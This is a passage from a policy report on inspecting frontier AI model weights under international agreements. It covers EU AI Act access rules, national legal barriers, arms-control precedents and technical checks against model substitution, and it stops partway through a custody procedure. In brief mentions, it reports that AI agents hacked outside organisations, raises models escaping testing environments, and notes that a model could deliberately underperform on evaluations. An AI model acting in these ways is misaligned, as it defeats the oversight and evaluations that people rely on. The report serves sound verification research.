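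The broader reading relies on the open-ended list and the employee clause, since some employees can presumably copy the weights. Article 78 also requires authorities to protect the data they collect and to delete it once they no longer need it, and the regulation extends these duties to outside experts. A duty to delete would be pointless if they could never hold data. The Commission could therefore probably justify asking for a copy if it could show that more limited access would not be enough, for instance because a test required weeks of computation on machines the developer did not control. Relying on this argument would be unwise, so a treaty should state whether inspectors may take a copy and, if so, where they keep it, for how long, and who confirms its deletion.

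### How the draft changed

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* quote or summarise the draft's wording, so readers can see what the industry's objections achieved.

Two trade associations objected. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove weights from the list. CCIA Europe, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), asked that access to a model be a last resort after documents had proved insufficient, and that programming interfaces be preferred over deeper access.

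| Subject | March draft | What industry asked for | Final text, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Listed | Remove them (BSA) | Listed |
| Employee-level access | Listed | Remove it (BSA) | Listed, and access "not limited to" it |
| Link to the purpose | No necessity test, in BSA's reading | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Access must be "appropriate" to the objectives |
| Changing the system's state | Allowed | Inspection only (BSA) | Allowed |
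| Developer's logs of the Commission's access | Commission may have logging disabled and removed | Keep the logs | Commission may have logging disabled |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | A right to object (CCIA Europe) | Developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks (CCIA Europe) | At least 21 days |

The industry lost on the weights and won some smaller points. The employee clause arguably became wider.

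BSA's arguments are worth taking seriously because a home state would make most of them too. BSA argues that compelled access contradicts regulators' growing expectation that developers keep strict custody of frontier weights. It cites a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which catalogued 38 ways of attacking weights. BSA also argues that the EU's own code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies give evaluators interfaces, on-site testing or secure hardware instead of the weights, and it thinks the AI Office could do its whole job that way. That may be true for many safety tests, but it is less convincing for forensic analysis, at least if the developer under suspicion controls the interface.

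The strongest argument internationally against compelled access is the precedent it would set. BSA warns that if Brussels can compel access to weights, governments with weaker security or hostile intentions can make the same demand. A treaty could help, because its parties could agree to examine one another's models for compliance only through the international body, and promise not to use domestic law for the same purpose.

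On the other side, Uuk (2026) welcomed the access to weights in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Uuk cited METR, an independent evaluator, which had acknowledged that its test of OpenAI's o3 model would not reliably have caught deliberate underperformance. Naming the weights in the regulation also leaves less room for long court battles over what the Act's vaguer phrase allows, which seems a good reason for treaty drafters to be just as specific.

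The two camps disagreed most sharply about logging. Uuk supported disabling it, because a developer that can watch the tests can adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that the Act obliges developers of the riskiest models to keep them secure, which is difficult without a record of who has accessed them. BSA added that a developer without logs cannot check that officials used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging protocol that both sides agree on in advance.

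A protocol of that kind would suit an international inspection better than the EU rule. No government that fears espionage will let a foreign team work on its leading company's weights without a record of what the team does. But the developer mainly needs to know what leaves the building, and the inspectors mainly need to hide which questions they are asking. The two sides could log every outgoing file and seal the record of queries until the inspection ends.

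### Experts and secrets

The Commission may appoint outside experts to conduct an evaluation. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout. They must also maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. But the regulation does not set a minimum standard for the protocols or require the experts to work in an approved facility.

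A developer can submit observations about an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations. The final text omits the 12-month ban Uuk had requested on experts joining an AI company after an evaluation, which is a significant gap in protection against leaks of know-how.

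Several rules protect confidentiality. Officials and experts are under the general EU duty of professional secrecy, which continues after they leave. In formal proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission may disclose business secrets in its file only under set conditions. The company under investigation can have lawyers and technical experts from outside the company read the unredacted file, but it must name them in advance. If one of them goes to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both that person and the company must inform the Commission. However, the Commission can override a claim of confidentiality. It gives the owner of the information a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information after at least another week.

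Lawyers will recognise these rules from competition cases, where they work well enough to keep a rival company from reading the file. An agreement between the United States and China would have to guard against theft by a foreign intelligence service, which the rules were not designed to prevent.

### Fines and the first four months

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company might still prefer to pay the fine if it thought that giving access would mean losing its best model. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could go further in extreme cases and restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

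The power to demand access took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The detailed rules followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

As of early December, the Commission's publicly reported steps did not include a demand for any developer's weights. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission sent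 more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Formal investigations could open as early as December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Even that case has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about it. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers has urged EU leaders to move from requests for information to evaluations. Its signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers claim about their use of computation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*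 (Uuk, 2026). The EU cannot yet perform this forensic task routinely.

The European Commission is still working out the practical details of deep access. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders receive employee-like access over an extended period. The workshop's questions include what access is appropriate, how long it should last, and how to resolve disputes about its scope. A treaty drafted now would copy a legal power that nobody has tested on model weights.

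### How a home state can refuse

The Commission's decisions bind a developer that wants to sell in Europe but not the developer's government, which may forbid the company to comply. An international body would face the same problem, and governments have several kinds of law they could use to forbid compliance.

Export control is the most obvious legal obstacle to giving international inspectors access to weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that put model weights on its list of controlled technology for the first time. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to send them abroad, with exceptions for companies from some allied countries. That May, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The United States therefore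 began 2026 with no active export control specifically for weights. That may soon change, because the department can write a new rule quickly. It can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it has done with makers of AI chips.

Keeping the weights in the United States would not necessarily avoid export controls. American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". "Release" includes letting the person inspect something in a way that reveals the technology. If the government put weights or training methods back on the control list, showing them to a Chinese inspector on a screen in San Francisco could require the same licence as shipping them to Beijing. Showing the inspector only a result, such as a parameter count, would be much less likely to require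 one.

The same rules contain a licence exception for equipment and technology going to nuclear safeguards inspections by the IAEA and to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States could solve the problem by adding an AI inspectorate to this exception. The change would be simple to draft, but it might be difficult to get approved.

Secrecy law is harder to work around. If a developer has trained a version of its model on classified material for a military customer, the government can treat that version's weights as classified and withhold them from any foreigner. An inspecting body might accept this for the military version but still insist on access to the commercial model it came from. But a dishonest government could also classify a model that violates the agreement to keep inspectors from examining it.

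China has comparable laws. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate may not count as a law enforcement body, but few Chinese companies would risk testing this. China also restricts exports of certain AI technologies, and its state secrets law is broad enough to cover much technical information. In practice, access therefore depends on government approval, whatever the developer's position.

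Trade treaties provide a weaker objection. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each of them to demand the source code of another member's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling it. But it allows a regulator to demand the code for a specific investigation if the regulator protects it from unauthorised disclosure. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and billions of numbers probably do not count as an algorithm. In any case, these clauses limit what one government may impose on another's companies, so they hardly matter if the home state has agreed to the inspection.

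A state can change all of these laws when it joins an agreement, but its legislature may not agree to do so. The United States has faced this problem before.

### The American conditions on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows unusually intrusive inspections. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and the inspected state has no general right to refuse. Inspectors can send samples to laboratories abroad if they cannot analyse them on site.

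The United States signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it for more than four years. Opponents argued, among other things, that foreign inspectors would steal the secrets of American chemical companies. The Senate gave its consent by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, and attached 28 conditions.

Condition 18 of the resolution of ratification required the president to certify to the Senate, before completing ratification, that no sample collected in the United States under the convention would go to a laboratory outside American territory. Condition 28 requires a search warrant when the owner of a site does not consent to an inspection. For a challenge inspection, this must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Senate voted to drop five other conditions, including one that would have made the president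 reject inspectors from certain countries.

The right to refuse an inspection came later, in section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, although writers on the convention sometimes describe it as a condition of ratification. Under that section, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Act does not require the president to prove this to anyone outside the government.

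Both provisions are hard to reconcile with the convention, which forbids reservations to its articles. Under the condition on samples, American laboratories would have to confirm anything suspicious that inspectors found in the United States. Other governments would have reason to doubt the result even if the laboratories were honest. Section 307 goes further because it turns an obligation into a choice, and any other member could claim the same choice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has had to find out how serious this is.

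More constructively, the 1998 Act also lets a company sue the US government for damages if it suffers a loss because an international inspector disclosed its secrets, and lets the president impose sanctions on those who profited from the disclosure. This gave companies a remedy at home without requiring the inspectors' organisation to submit to American courts, which international organisations generally resist. An AI agreement could include a similar arrangement, although money would not make up for the loss of a frontier model to a rival state.

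The United States took a similar position on nuclear inspections. It accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards, but excluded anything that would expose activities of direct national security significance. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it was accepting inspections voluntarily, so the exclusion did less damage to the agreement's purpose.

The Senate would not let even chemical samples leave the country, and a copy of a frontier model is worth far more to a thief. American negotiators might accept the transfer of model weights in a treaty and then lose it in the ratification debate, perhaps after other states had made concessions in return. A safer agreement would let inspectors reach a finding even if no weights ever crossed a border. Inspections are still possible under a ban on copies leaving the country, but a right of refusal like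 section 307 could rule them out, because a state with something to hide would use it.

### What draft agreements and governments offer

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding international treaty specifically on AI, offers little help in securing a legal right to model weights. It opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts activities that protect national security and does not create an inspectorate.

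Private drafts are much more ambitious. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities. A new international technical body would monitor how the chips were used and could carry out challenge inspections.

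MIRI's approach relies mainly on controlling chips, so that inspectors catch a prohibited training run before there is a finished model to examine. Finished weights matter more under an agreement like Daley's, where large models would be legal and disputes would be about which ones developers had declared. MIRI's agreement would still need forensic analysis if an unexplained model turned up. It would probably also be harder to negotiate, because governments would have to agree to stop training large models. A government that had agreed to this would already have given up most of what it could protect by refusing an inspection.

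Neither of the two governments that matter most has proposed anything close to this. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead work on using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States was therefore not opposed to verification in general, but its proposal covered biological weapons rather than AI models.

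China is more supportive of international institutions in its public statements. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and it wants the UN to play a central role. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also emphasises national sovereignty and developing countries' access to the technology. China has not offered to open its developers' weights to foreign inspectors, and these documents do not commit it to doing so.

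The EU is trying to change the American position. According to Uuk's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, it renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections of November 2026, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The open letter to EU leaders also calls on the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. Any of these might eventually house an inspectorate, but for now they are forums for discussion.

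### The terms a mandate has to fix

The European rules and the American conditions both suggest where a mandate would run into difficulty, if governments ever drafted one.

A treaty would first have to define what triggers an inspection. A sensible start is the EU's rule that the Commission may examine a model when the documents are insufficient. For a limit on training, the trigger could be a mismatch between chip records and declared training runs, or a model that appears too large for its declared training history. The inspecting body should have to give its reasons in writing. It should not need the home state's approval, though a council of member states could be allowed to stop an abusive request, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

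The scope should name the model and the question, and list the items inspectors may use. "Access to the weights" is too vague, given the uncertainty in Brussels over whether it includes a copy. If the question is how much computation the developer used, the list should include checkpoints and training records, and specify which of these only a program may read. The drafters also need to decide whether inspectors may investigate a second violation they discover by accident.

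The developer needs a deadline for providing access, and the inspectors need enough time to finish. Uuk criticised the EU's draft for leaving the length of an evaluation to the Commission's discretion, and the final text does not set one either. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts no more than 84 hours unless the parties agree to extend it, which would be far too short to rerun parts of a model's training. The developer should also be legally required to preserve evidence as soon as it receives the first notice, because otherwise it could delete checkpoints in the weeks before the visit.

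States need a chance to object to particular inspectors before a dispute begins. The chemical weapons inspectorate circulates a list of names, and members can reject any of them in advance. This prevents a government from using objections to delay an inspection it fears. An AI inspectorate would need to restrict its inspectors' later employment for longer than the EU does, and the restrictions should cover government AI programmes as well as companies.

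A determined developer could do the most damage through appeals. It can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, but the challenge does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders a suspension. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the March draft gave developers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The complaint is fair when compliance may permanently reveal a secret. An agreement could provide for a small standing panel that rules within a few days. In the meantime, the developer would preserve the evidence and the inspectors would continue tests that do not need the weights.

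The last term sets the consequence of refusal. A fine makes sense for a company, but the refusal that matters will often come from a government, possibly in good faith. The mandate could let a state decline a particular form of access on security grounds if it offered another way to answer the same question by a fixed date. If it offered no adequate alternative, the refusal would count as a violation, and the other parties could suspend their own obligations. A state could still keep a right of refusal like the American one, but using it would put the agreement at risk.

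## Checking that the weights supplied are the right ones

Whatever rights a mandate gives inspectors, someone working for the developer will usually hand them the weights or load the weights onto the machine they use. A developer with something to hide could supply an older model that it trained within the limit, or a cheap new one that imitates the suspect model's answers. It could also alter the suspect model's weights before supplying them, to remove the traces that forensic tests look for. The inspectors might then run every test correctly and clear the wrong model.

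A developer could supply the wrong weights under any of the three arrangements. Under custody transfer, the inspecting body may end up guarding them. On site, inspectors can watch a technician load a file, but the file's name doesn't prove that it contains the right weights. A secure enclave can attest which file it ran, but not that the developer's customers use the same one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list confidence that the model is the right one as the first condition for evaluating another country's model. They add that developers often change a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it, not necessarily to deceive anyone.

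Commercial motives alone can lead a supplier to substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests are evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that passing in one period is weak evidence of passing in the next. A state hiding a treaty violation would have far more at stake than a reseller saving on computing costs.

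### A hash recorded in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string, typically 256 bits, that a computer calculates from the whole weight file and that changes if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore deposit a model's hash with the inspecting body when training ends or deployment begins. At the inspection, the inspectors compute the hash of the file they receive and compare it with the deposited one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a home state has little reason to object to the deposit.

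A match proves only that the developer has supplied the file it committed to, not that customers use that file or that the developer trained it as declared. A developer that deposits the hash of a decoy at the start will pass this check every time. Scher and Thiergart would compare hashes from training, evaluation and deployment, with secure hardware computing them as the model runs. In 2024 they thought this was mostly solved in principle and one to four years from being feasible, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand a state's attacks. MIRI's *Summary* of their work repeats the doubt in 2026.

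A hash check can also reject the right weights. Developers may split the same weights across machines in different ways, or round them to fewer bits to serve customers more cheaply, and each version has its own hash. A developer that supplied the wrong weights could falsely blame the mismatch on a format conversion. An agreement would therefore need to fix a storage format for the master copy and require a hash for each version in service, with a record of how the developer made it. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-resistant version histories, which could also show that one model is a slightly modified copy of another.

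### The Huawei centre

Britain faced this difficulty with telephone equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearances examined the software in equipment it sold to British operators. From 2015 an oversight board reported each year on how far the government could rely on the centre's work. A senior British cyber-security official chaired the board, which included representatives of the government, the telecoms industry and Huawei.

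The centre's staff read source code, the instructions that programmers write. Equipment in the field runs binaries, the machine-readable files built from that code. To show that it had reviewed the right code, the centre needed to build the binaries itself and get the same files that Huawei had shipped. In 2018 the board reported that the centre could not reliably do this. Huawei's build process was complex and poorly controlled, and some of its tools did not give the same result every time. The board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. A year later it reported no material progress and said it was difficult to be confident that different deployments of similar Huawei equipment were equally secure.

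Even with years of access and the full source code, the reviewers could not establish that the software they were examining was what customers ran. British officials believed the defects they found came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. But careless record-keeping can leave inspectors as unable to vouch for a file as deliberate deception would. An AI agreement should require developers to rehearse the matching procedure on a harmless model before any dispute begins, and should set a deadline for fixing whatever fails.

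### Comparing the weights with the live service

If the developer sells access to the model, inspectors can send the same prompts to the public service and to the supplied weights and compare the responses. This check requires no earlier records, but it works only if the service is still running the version under suspicion.

Comparing the text of models' answers is a weak test. In earlier work, software that learns each model's style told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it could not distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to eight bits. Asking the model its name is no better, because the provider can secretly instruct it to give a false one.

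Statistical tests that compare many answers at once can detect some rounded copies, at least of larger models. But when Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that took 20 per cent of its answers from a rounded copy and the rest from the genuine model, a test of this kind did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so inspectors should buy access through ordinary accounts and use prompts that look like normal traffic.

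Token probabilities are much more sensitive to changes in the weights. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders cannot use them to check a closed model because they have no reference copy. An inspecting body would have one, or at least the file that the developer presents as one. Its mandate should therefore require the developer to provide token probabilities through its public service, even if the service does not normally offer them.

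The simpler check of looking for identical text may fail even when the random element in the model's choice of words is switched off. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts, and the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines.

### Re-running logged outputs

Rounding is a large part of the reason the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s together first makes the total 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different AI chips split long sums differently, and even the same chip may regroup them depending on how many other requests it is handling.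 If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference decides which comes next, and the rest of the answer diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model, with randomness switched off, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

Their method checks the answer one token at a time. The service keeps the prompt, the answer and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The verifier feeds the logged text through the supplied weights and calculates, for every candidate token i at each position,

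z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature (which sets how much randomness to allow) and g_i is the random noise that the seed generates. The service should have chosen the token with the highest z. If it logged a different one, the gap between the two values measures how badly the logged token fits. The verifier continues from the logged text at every position, so an early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

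Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method identified weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took thousands. When they allowed for a mix of hardware, they could not distinguish the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, from one model's normal variation. A completely different model should be much easier to detect than any of these changes.

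If re-running the logged requests on the supplied weights reproduces the logged answers, that is good evidence that those weights produced them. Statistical comparison cannot show this, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, because it establishes only that two sets of answers are similar overall. But re-running requires the seeds, the sampling code and the logs. For some mixture-of-experts models it also requires whole batches of requests because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, the sub-network handling one request can depend on the others in its batch.

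The same report estimates that storing usage data adds around 0.01 per cent, or less, to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the logs may contain medical records or government secrets. One of the report's suggestions is to delete the logs after a few days, but then they would be gone before inspectors arrived months later. Keeping a small random sample for longer would suit inspectors better.

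Developers could also defeat the method by falsifying the logs or omitting entries. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a provider that serves customers from one model and answers a verifier's queries from another. To prevent this, the provider has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. It can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. That final hash can commit the provider to a million records, and proving that any one of them is in the set takes about 20 hashes.

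*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on the data centre's external cables to hash everything that passes through. The developer would keep the data, and the verifier would keep only the hashes. The developer could also monitor everything the verifier's equipment sent out. The system is still a design and depends on guards to make sure there are no hidden cables.

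### How many outputs to check

Suppose that another model served a share p of the traffic, and that inspectors re-run k logged outputs chosen at random. If every check gives the right answer, the chance of catching at least one substituted output is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a share of 1 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of detection, k is 299. All 299 outputs must match for the service to pass.

| Share served by another model | Outputs that must match for 95% detection |
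|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total volume, so 299 checks work as well for a billion outputs as for a million. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula to show that 3,200 checks would detect false records with 96 per cent confidence if they made up 0.1 per cent of the total.

Checks sometimes raise false alarms. If one honest output in a hundred fails because of hardware differences, 299 checks of an honest service will produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the failure rate with the rate they expect from an honest service. If 1 per cent of outputs were substituted, the failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to roughly 2 per cent, and inspectors would need about 1,600 checks to detect the difference. They could reduce that number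 by repeating the failed checks on the type of hardware that the service originally used.

The sample also covers only what is in the log. If only the developer's own researchers use an undeclared model, and their traffic bypasses the log, no number of checks will find the model.

### Re-running segments of training

Comparing the supplied model's outputs with a service's can connect the two, but cannot show how the developer trained the model. To check the training, inspectors can re-run parts of it between saved checkpoints, as they might when estimating computation. *OVIG* (2026) notes that they need a record of which data went into each batch as well as the checkpoints.

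*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to check the weights supplied without storing every checkpoint. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer commits to its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. A public random number generated after the commitment then selects the segments to check, and the developer can delete the checkpoints for the rest. The verifier re-runs each selected segment and measures how far its result is from the developer's, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the segment is honest, the two results should differ only by rounding noise. Deleting checkpoints has a drawback for a treaty, because inspectors who become suspicious a year later cannot choose new segments.

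Allowing for rounding noise also leaves some room to cheat. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, which an approximate check might miss. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of the data, of every sum and of the communication between machines, and recorded a hash at every step. Even without hashing, training was about five times slower than with standard software, and few frontier developers would accept that slowdown to make inspection easier.

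Even with exact replay, a small sample is unlikely to catch a single altered step. Training on 400 billion tokens took roughly 85,000 steps, so 299 random checks would have about a 0.35 per cent chance of finding one altered step. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them. Small samples are less of a problem when checking a limit on computation, because hiding a large amount of training would usually mean falsifying many segments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an exception, in which a developer joins records from separate runs and leaves discrepancies only at the joins. It recommends looking for these discrepancies by running tests that need little computation on every segment. It also recommends examining the training code, since a dishonest program could write in prepared weights instead of learning them.

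Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace this re-running. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the cryptographic commitments. For now, the best available way to link a training record to a service is to replay the training and check that the final weights have the same hash as the deployed model.

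### A model that nobody declared

In the dispute over an undeclared training run, the developer can offer its declared model for inspection. The hash matches, the public service gives the right answers and the training segments replay correctly. These results show that the declared model is genuine, but not whether the developer has another one.

Even if the developer admitted to a second model and produced a file, the inspectors would have no deposited hash, public service or logs to compare it with. The developer would probably have no training records either, or would claim to have none. It could supply a smaller model trained within the limit, and these checks would not expose the switch.

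To detect a secret model, Scher and Thiergart suggest intelligence work, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They expect a powerful model in wide use to have visible economic effects, but a developer could use one for AI research or cyber operations without attracting much attention. Chip records might show that a training run took place without identifying the weights it produced. A whistleblower could give inspectors saved answers from the secret model to compare with those from the supplied weights, though Karvonen and colleagues estimate that some tests need five to ten times as many samples without the random seeds.

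An agreement that requires developers to keep training records for every model above a certain size should also require them to deposit a hash of the weights as soon as training ends, whether or not they deploy the model, and to log internal use. A developer could still break these rules, but failing to deposit a hash would then itself be a violation.

### Parchin

A home state may insist that only the developer's staff touch the machines holding the weights. The IAEA accepted a similar condition in 2015 at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran. The agency had information that Iran had installed a large chamber there for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. It asked to visit in early 2012, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed Iran altering buildings and moving earth around the site. In July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran and the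 agency agreed on how to settle questions about Iran's past work and made a separate confidential arrangement for Parchin.

In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of that arrangement, under which Iranian experts would collect the samples. Critics in the US Congress and elsewhere complained that Iran would be inspecting itself. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, said he could think of no other case in which a country under investigation had been allowed to do this. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that such claims misrepresented the agency's work and that the arrangements were technically sound and consistent with long-established practice.

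Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iranian staff took the samples in September without inspectors present. Amano visited the building on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. He said that the Iranians had swabbed places of interest to the agency, under its monitoring, and that the agency could confirm the integrity of the process and the authenticity of the samples.

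The agency's December report gave some support to both sides. The agency's laboratories had found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to indicate that Iran had used nuclear material there. The agency rejected Iran's account of what the building was for, but said that the alterations since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Splitting the samples between more laboratories would not have helped, because all the swabs came from the same altered building.

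Amano's defence is reasonable within limits. Inspectors can let the inspected party handle the evidence if the inspectors choose where it comes from and watch without interruption. For weights, they would choose the servers, observe the copying and compute the hash on their own equipment. But Iran had more than three years between the first request and the sampling, and a developer could retrain or replace a model in weeks. Unless the hash was deposited before the request arrived, inspectors may end up supervising the copying of weights that have already been changed.

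## Handing a copy to an international body

Once inspectors have confirmed that they have the right weights, the inspecting body could take a copy to its own laboratory, where its analysts would have more freedom to examine it than under any other arrangement. But a complete copy of the developer's product would then be in a building the developer does not control, and the developer would probably have nobody to sue if the copy leaked.

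### What a copy allows

Forensic analysts often have to change their plans in response to what they find. An analyst checking whether a model descends from a particular parent may find that it looks more like a different one, and want to compare it with several others. If the laboratory has a copy, the analyst can start that work the same day. On a supervised visit, the analyst might need the developer's agreement, and asking for it would reveal what the inspectors had noticed.

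A copy also lets the body return to the weights when methods improve or fail. For instance, an inspectorate that had estimated the number of training tokens from rounding damage in 2024 would have needed to re-examine the weights a year later. In a similar case, IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, and Iran said they had come in on imported equipment. Two years later Pakistan let the agency examine centrifuge parts from the same source, and the comparison largely supported Iran's explanation.

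With their own copy, analysts can fine-tune the model without changing the version that customers use. A second laboratory can repeat a disputed test, which matters when one government has accused another. The developer can't alter the results on its own machines because the tests run elsewhere. However, the laboratory still needs code to run the model, so it would have to read the developer's code closely or write its own.

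The copy does not replace the training records, which the body would still have to request.

### The equipment

The chips that run large models, known as accelerators, normally hold the weights in their own fast memory. If a model has 2 terabytes of weights and each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the laboratory needs at least eleven accelerators just to load the model. Manufacturers commonly sell them in servers of eight, so the laboratory would need two servers, which would leave some memory free for intermediate results.

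Sixteen accelerators are enough for a lot of testing. Processing a token with a model that has 50 billion active parameters takes about 100 billion operations. If each accelerator has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 30 per cent efficiency, the sixteen together could process a billion tokens in about six hours.

Fine-tuning the model usually takes more memory than loading it. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages alongside the weights. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, which requires at least 84 accelerators in eleven servers. Another method freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, so it needs little more memory than loading the model.

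Eleven servers could also check parts of the training record. Repeating a full run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations would take them about 11 years, but repeating a thousandth of it would take four days. At 2025 prices the servers would cost a few million dollars, a small part of the OPCW's yearly budget of roughly €80 million, though guarding the room properly would probably cost much more than the servers.

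### From the developer's vault to the laboratory

No international inspectorate has taken custody of a closed frontier model, so the following procedure is a proposal. It combines controls that developers and arms inspectors already use.

1. At the developer's premises, both sides compute the hash of the weight file and compare it with the one on deposit. They then encrypt the file with a new key.
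2. They split the key into shares and give each share to a different holder. The shares travel separately from the data.
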